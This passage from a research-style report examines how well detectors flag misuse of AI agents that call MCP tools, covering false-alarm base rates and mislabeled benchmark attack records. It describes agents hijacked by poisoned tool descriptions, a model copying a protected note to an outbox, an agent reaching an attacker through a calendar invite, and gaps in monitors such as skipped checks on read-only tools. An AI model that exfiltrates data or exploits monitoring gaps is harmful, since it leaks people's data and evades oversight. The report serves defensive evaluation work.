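None of these tests measured whether unusual `server/discover` or `tools/list` requests are a sign of misuse. The tests by Zavrak, by Liu and colleagues, and by Del Rosario all began with the tool calls. AegisMCP comes closest because it records when an agent registers a new server, but registration happens after the agent has learned of the server. MindGuard deals with the content of tool descriptions, which the model receives through a tool listing, but it doesn't examine the listing requests.

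*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's MCP scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 sessions to test whether a check before the agent starts could identify the malicious ones. The comparison excluded 2,068 sessions that used only built-in tools and so had no MCP server to scan. This kind of check can find a suspicious tool description, but it can't show that someone requested the list for a bad reason.

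*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a program between client and server that would use the requests themselves to detect attacks. The paper divides an attack into six stages and lists `tools/list` calls among the signs of the first stage, reconnaissance. The program would assign each call to a stage and look for suspicious progress through the stages over ten calls. For example, it would issue a warning if an agent went straight from reconnaissance to sensitive data. It would treat a changed tool definition as a sign of a later stage.

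Nobody has run ChainWatch. Narayan and colleagues traced five known attacks through the design on paper and chose the values for each call themselves, so the exercise can't show how often ChainWatch would be wrong. They explain that no existing benchmark has the labeled sessions they would need. False alarms seem likely, because Marta's assistant, like an intruder, lists the tools and then goes straight to customer contracts. Caching could also hide an intruder's tool listing.

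Real company traffic is almost as scarce in these tests. RAS-Eval, ATBench, AgentDrift and AgentDojo are research benchmarks, and the data for AegisMCP and for Del Rosario's test were synthetic. The exception is an exercise that Liu and colleagues ran at a technology company that uses an agent in production to search software for security flaws. The company's own testers attacked the agent in an authorized sandbox. They created 140 sessions with a disturbed order or altered content, and TraceAegis flagged 132 of them (94.3%). It also detected 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool replies.

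The paper reports 94.3% accuracy, but this figure is recall, because all 140 sessions were attacks. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the agent's ordinary sessions TraceAegis would have flagged. The agent also follows a fixed five-step workflow, which makes it easy to recognize when steps are out of order. No test in this group used records of an employee misusing an agent, or of an agent reading data that nobody meant it to have.

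## From test scores to alarms in daily use

Attacks would be far rarer in a company's traffic than in benchmark data, so ordinary work would trigger most of a detector's alarms.

### One detector's alarms in 10,000 sessions

Suppose Marta's company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month, and 10 of them contain an attack. The company installs the XGBoost detector, which caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones in Zavrak's test.

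```
attacks caught = 10 × 0.927    = 9.27
false alarms   = 9,990 × 0.071 = 709.29
precision      = 9.27 / (9.27 + 709.29) ≈ 1.3%
```

About one alarm in 78 would be real. Checking them all, at ten minutes each, would take about 120 hours a month. The table repeats the calculation with 100 attacks, and with the random forest, which had a recall of 96.6% and a false-positive rate of 19.1%.

| Detector | Attacked sessions, of 10,000 | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
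|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 10 | 9.3 | 709 | 1.3% |
| XGBoost | 100 | 92.7 | 703 | 12% |
| Random forest | 10 | 9.7 | 1,908 | 0.5% |
| Random forest | 100 | 96.6 | 1,891 | 4.9% |

With 10 attacks a month, the random forest would catch one more attack than XGBoost about every ten weeks. In that time, analysts would have to handle roughly 3,000 more false alarms.

The attack rates here are invented, and the error rates may differ in real use. On ATBench, XGBoost caught 64.3% of attacks and flagged 27.4% of harmless sessions. At those rates, the first example would produce about six correct alarms and 2,700 false ones. The 7.1% false alarm rate is also rough, because each of Zavrak's three runs tested only about 120 harmless sessions and produced eight or nine false alarms.

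The problem long predates AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson believed that staff would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if few were real, though the paper didn't test this.

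In the first example, XGBoost's false-positive rate would have to fall from 7.1% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. A company could lower the rate by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then catch fewer attacks. Zavrak doesn't report how many attacks XGBoost would still catch at such a low rate.

### Why the false-alarm rate can rise after installation

An alarm threshold chosen on one set of sessions may not suit another. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested detectors that read a language model's internal activity. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to hold the false alarm rate to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 attack cases.

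Gao also gives a formula for the minimum amount of data needed to set a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, a company needs at least 59 independent harmless sessions. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000. Marta's weekly renewal question would count as far fewer independent sessions than the number of times she asks it.

A buyer should also ask whether a vendor's false-alarm rate applies to calls or sessions. If a detector flags 5% of harmless calls and each call is independent, 64% of harmless sessions with 20 calls will trigger at least one alarm. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the rate per episode in an experiment where one agent pressed another to reveal a secret. The typical harmless episode had 23 calls, and 59% of harmless episodes triggered an alarm. This was lower than the 69% expected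 if calls were independent, because the alarms clustered in the same episodes.

That detector caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. This precision is much higher than 1.3%, partly because about 2% of the calls leaked, compared with the one session in 1,000 assumed for Marta's company.

### An audit of 10,200 test records

All these calculations assume that the sessions marked as attacks in a test really were attacks. In August 2026, Ahmed and Abbas checked that assumption in their own earlier experiment and found that most of the attack labels were wrong (*Labels Are Not Endpoints*).

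The experiment gave four small open models simple tasks and MCP-style tools. Some tools returned weather reports, stock levels or a protected internal note, and another wrote messages to a simulated outbox. Each task came in three versions: one with clean descriptions, one with poisoned tool descriptions, and one with a poisoned summary of what the tools could do.

The experiment produced 10,200 records, but Ahmed and Abbas found only 180 distinct requests among them, built from 15 underlying tasks. Some requests had been run 162 times. Because the models always gave the same answer to the same request, the repeats tested the software's consistency but provided no new evidence about attacks.

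The original scoring program had a worse problem. If a description was poisoned and the agent used at least two tools, the program could record a successful attack even when the agent had done exactly what the user asked. The same behavior with clean descriptions could not receive that label. Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple test for this error:

```
score(behavior, clean) = score(behavior, poisoned)
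```

If the score changes while the behavior stays the same, the label doesn't measure behavior. In the experiment, 31 labels changed.

Ahmed and Abbas then rebuilt the results from the calls the software had actually run. They organize the evidence as a chain of seven links, and if any link breaks, the conclusion that depends on it cannot be drawn.

| Link | Question | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
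| Intended condition | What should differ between versions? | Poisoned descriptions, attack texts from other benchmarks, and defenses |
| Delivered text | What did the request to the model contain? | The poisoned descriptions, but none of the planned attack texts |
| Exposure | Did the condition take effect during the run? | The defense labels changed neither the prompts nor the outputs |
| Executed behavior | Which calls did the software run? | 84 of the 180 requests failed the rules for a valid record |
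| Authorization | Did the calls go beyond the permitted task? | 58 supposed attacks were authorized work |
| Blind outcome | Does the label ignore the test condition? | The original label did not |
| Unit of analysis | How many separate cases are there? | 180 requests, rather than 10,200 |

The 58 were among the 70 requests that the original program had labeled as successful attacks or hijacking attempts. The corrected results contain 89 authorized completions, three failures at harmless tasks, three confirmed transfers of the protected note and one unauthorized message without it. The other 84 requests show neither an attack nor resistance to one. They include all 45 requests to Mistral-7B, so a careless count could have made that model look perfectly secure.

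In each of the three confirmed transfers, the agent read the note, as its task allowed, then made an extra call that put the full text in the outbox. A matching hash confirmed the copy. All three transfers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, under poisoned descriptions, and the same tasks with clean descriptions produced none. This is good evidence that such transfers can happen, but three cases are too few to estimate how often.

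Two reviewers who didn't know the test conditions classified the 96 valid requests and agreed with each other on all of them. Their labels differed from those assigned under the corrected rules in four cases. One was the unauthorized message, which the reviewers labeled a successful attack but which was a hijacking attempt under the rules. Removing the test condition from the scoring therefore didn't settle what counts as success.

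### Attempts, unauthorized calls and confirmed transfers

Suppose a customer's note tricks Marta's assistant into writing to an outsider. The table separates three possible results.

| Outcome | Example | What the records must show |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted transfer | The assistant tries to email a contract, and the gateway blocks the call | The call, its contents and the block |
| Unauthorized call | The assistant sends the outsider a weather report | The completed call and the permission it exceeded |
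| Confirmed transfer | The assistant sends the outsider a contract | The read, the completed email and the contract's text in it |

The blocked email is a reason to investigate the note, but no data left the company. In the weather report case, the assistant exceeded its authority, although the message was harmless. Only the last case may require the company to tell a customer that an outsider has their contract.

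A single "attack" label can hide a detector's failure on the most serious cases. Suppose a test contains 60 blocked attempts, 30 unauthorized calls without protected data and 10 confirmed transfers. A detector that catches all the blocked attempts, 27 of the unauthorized calls and 3 of the transfers has a recall of 90%, even though it misses seven of the ten transfers.

The label can also count harmless work as an attack. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the same 258 test runs in two ways. Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool gave a success rate of 21.7% (56 runs). Checking the tool's arguments as well reduced the rate to 1.2% (three runs), because the agent often needed the same tool for its legitimate task. A detector that flagged only those 56 runs would have perfect precision under the first method,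 but 53 of its alarms would be false.

Other benchmarks define a successful attack differently. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the ASB benchmark counts a harmful tool call as a success even if the agent also refuses, and that 5–28% of ASB's successes include a refusal. Counting these cases is reasonable if the call itself does the damage. But *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) notes that "attack success rate" can mean anything from choosing a malicious tool to changing an outside system, and recommends separate scores for effects on the model, the agent and the system.

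A narrow definition of attack success can miss real harm too. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded test sessions from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions), with blocked attempts at L1 and effects on other people at L4. One defense removed the agent's email tool and cut the official attack success rate from 40% to 0%. In one session, however, the agent still reached the attacker by inviting their address to a calendar event, which the benchmark missed because it checked only for an email.

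### What an investigator has to show

If a customer asks whether an outsider has their contract, the company has to establish whether the agent read the contract, who was behind the request and where the text went, and a single alarm rarely provides all of this information.

A logged call to `list_contracts` shows that the agent requested contracts. To show that it received this one, the investigator needs the server's reply or a database log of the rows returned. To establish who or what prompted the request, the investigator needs a personal token and the assistant's own record. That record would show whether the email came from Marta's request or the customer's note.

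The email system's log can identify the recipient and show whether their mail server accepted the message. The investigator also needs the message itself to compare with the contract. If the assistant summarized the contract, the hashes won't match, and somebody has to compare the texts. Without the message, the company could say that the assistant read the contract and then emailed an outsider, but not that it sent the contract.

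The assistant's own account doesn't fill that gap. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) don't count an agent's claim that it disclosed a secret as proof of a leak. In one test, a program searches the messages the agent actually posted to a group chat. They also warn that a failed delivery doesn't show that an agent resisted an attack, so an investigator shouldn't treat a bounced email as evidence that the assistant behaved safely.

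Shaw's test software keeps a record that would suit this work. It includes every call with its arguments and result, any control that blocked a call, and the agent's final answer. A company would also need a dated record of what Marta's assistant was allowed to do. Without that record, the investigator has to decide after the event whether the email was unauthorized.

### Can a company reduce the number of alarms?

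A common reply to the alarm calculation is that a company doesn't have to act on every alarm. It could require two detectors to agree, or monitor only its most sensitive systems.

Raghav tested the first idea by stopping an agent only when two detectors flagged the same call. When both approaches were limited to stopping about one harmless episode in 20, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaks, while the main detector alone caught 10. The second detector missed most leaks at such strict settings, so requiring agreement discarded some correct alarms.

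Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that flagged 8.5% of harmless actions by the company's coding agent. Having a language model reason about each flagged action cut that rate to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the rates for real cases imply that the extra review would raise precision from about 1% to 17% but miss roughly one more dangerous action. A stricter filter alone might achieve some of this gain, but Anthropic doesn't report how one would have performed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that several plans now use the feature by default.

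The feature also skips the check for built-in tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files. This saves work when the main danger is a deleted database. But the departing colleague only has to read contracts, so a company that exempted all reading tools would never check his requests.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of monitoring only sensitive MCP servers. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 sessions involve such servers, and these include eight of the ten attacks. XGBoost would catch about seven attacks among 70 false alarms, a precision of nearly 10%, but the other two attacks would go unmonitored. If the attacks were spread evenly across all sessions, precision would stay at 1.3%. The company also has to know which servers are sensitive, and it could easily miss a contracts server if everyone has forgotten that the server can access payroll.

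AI agents can also help separate real alarms from false ones. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 794 cases that included password guessing and unauthorized access. The agent recognized 97.1% of the real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. At those rates, it would cut the 709 false alarms to about 190 and raise precision from 1.3% to about 4.5%. Most of the remaining alarms would still be false, and the agent may perform differently on MCP sessions.

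Such an agent also depends on the logs it can search. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI investigators on 1,247 alerts, including 225 real attacks, and linked empty searches to dismissed attacks. An improved system, AIDA, missed only seven attacks. It missed four of the ten for which a search came back empty and three of the other 215. At Marta's company, searching the database log for her name would return nothing, because every read is logged under `svc_contracts`.
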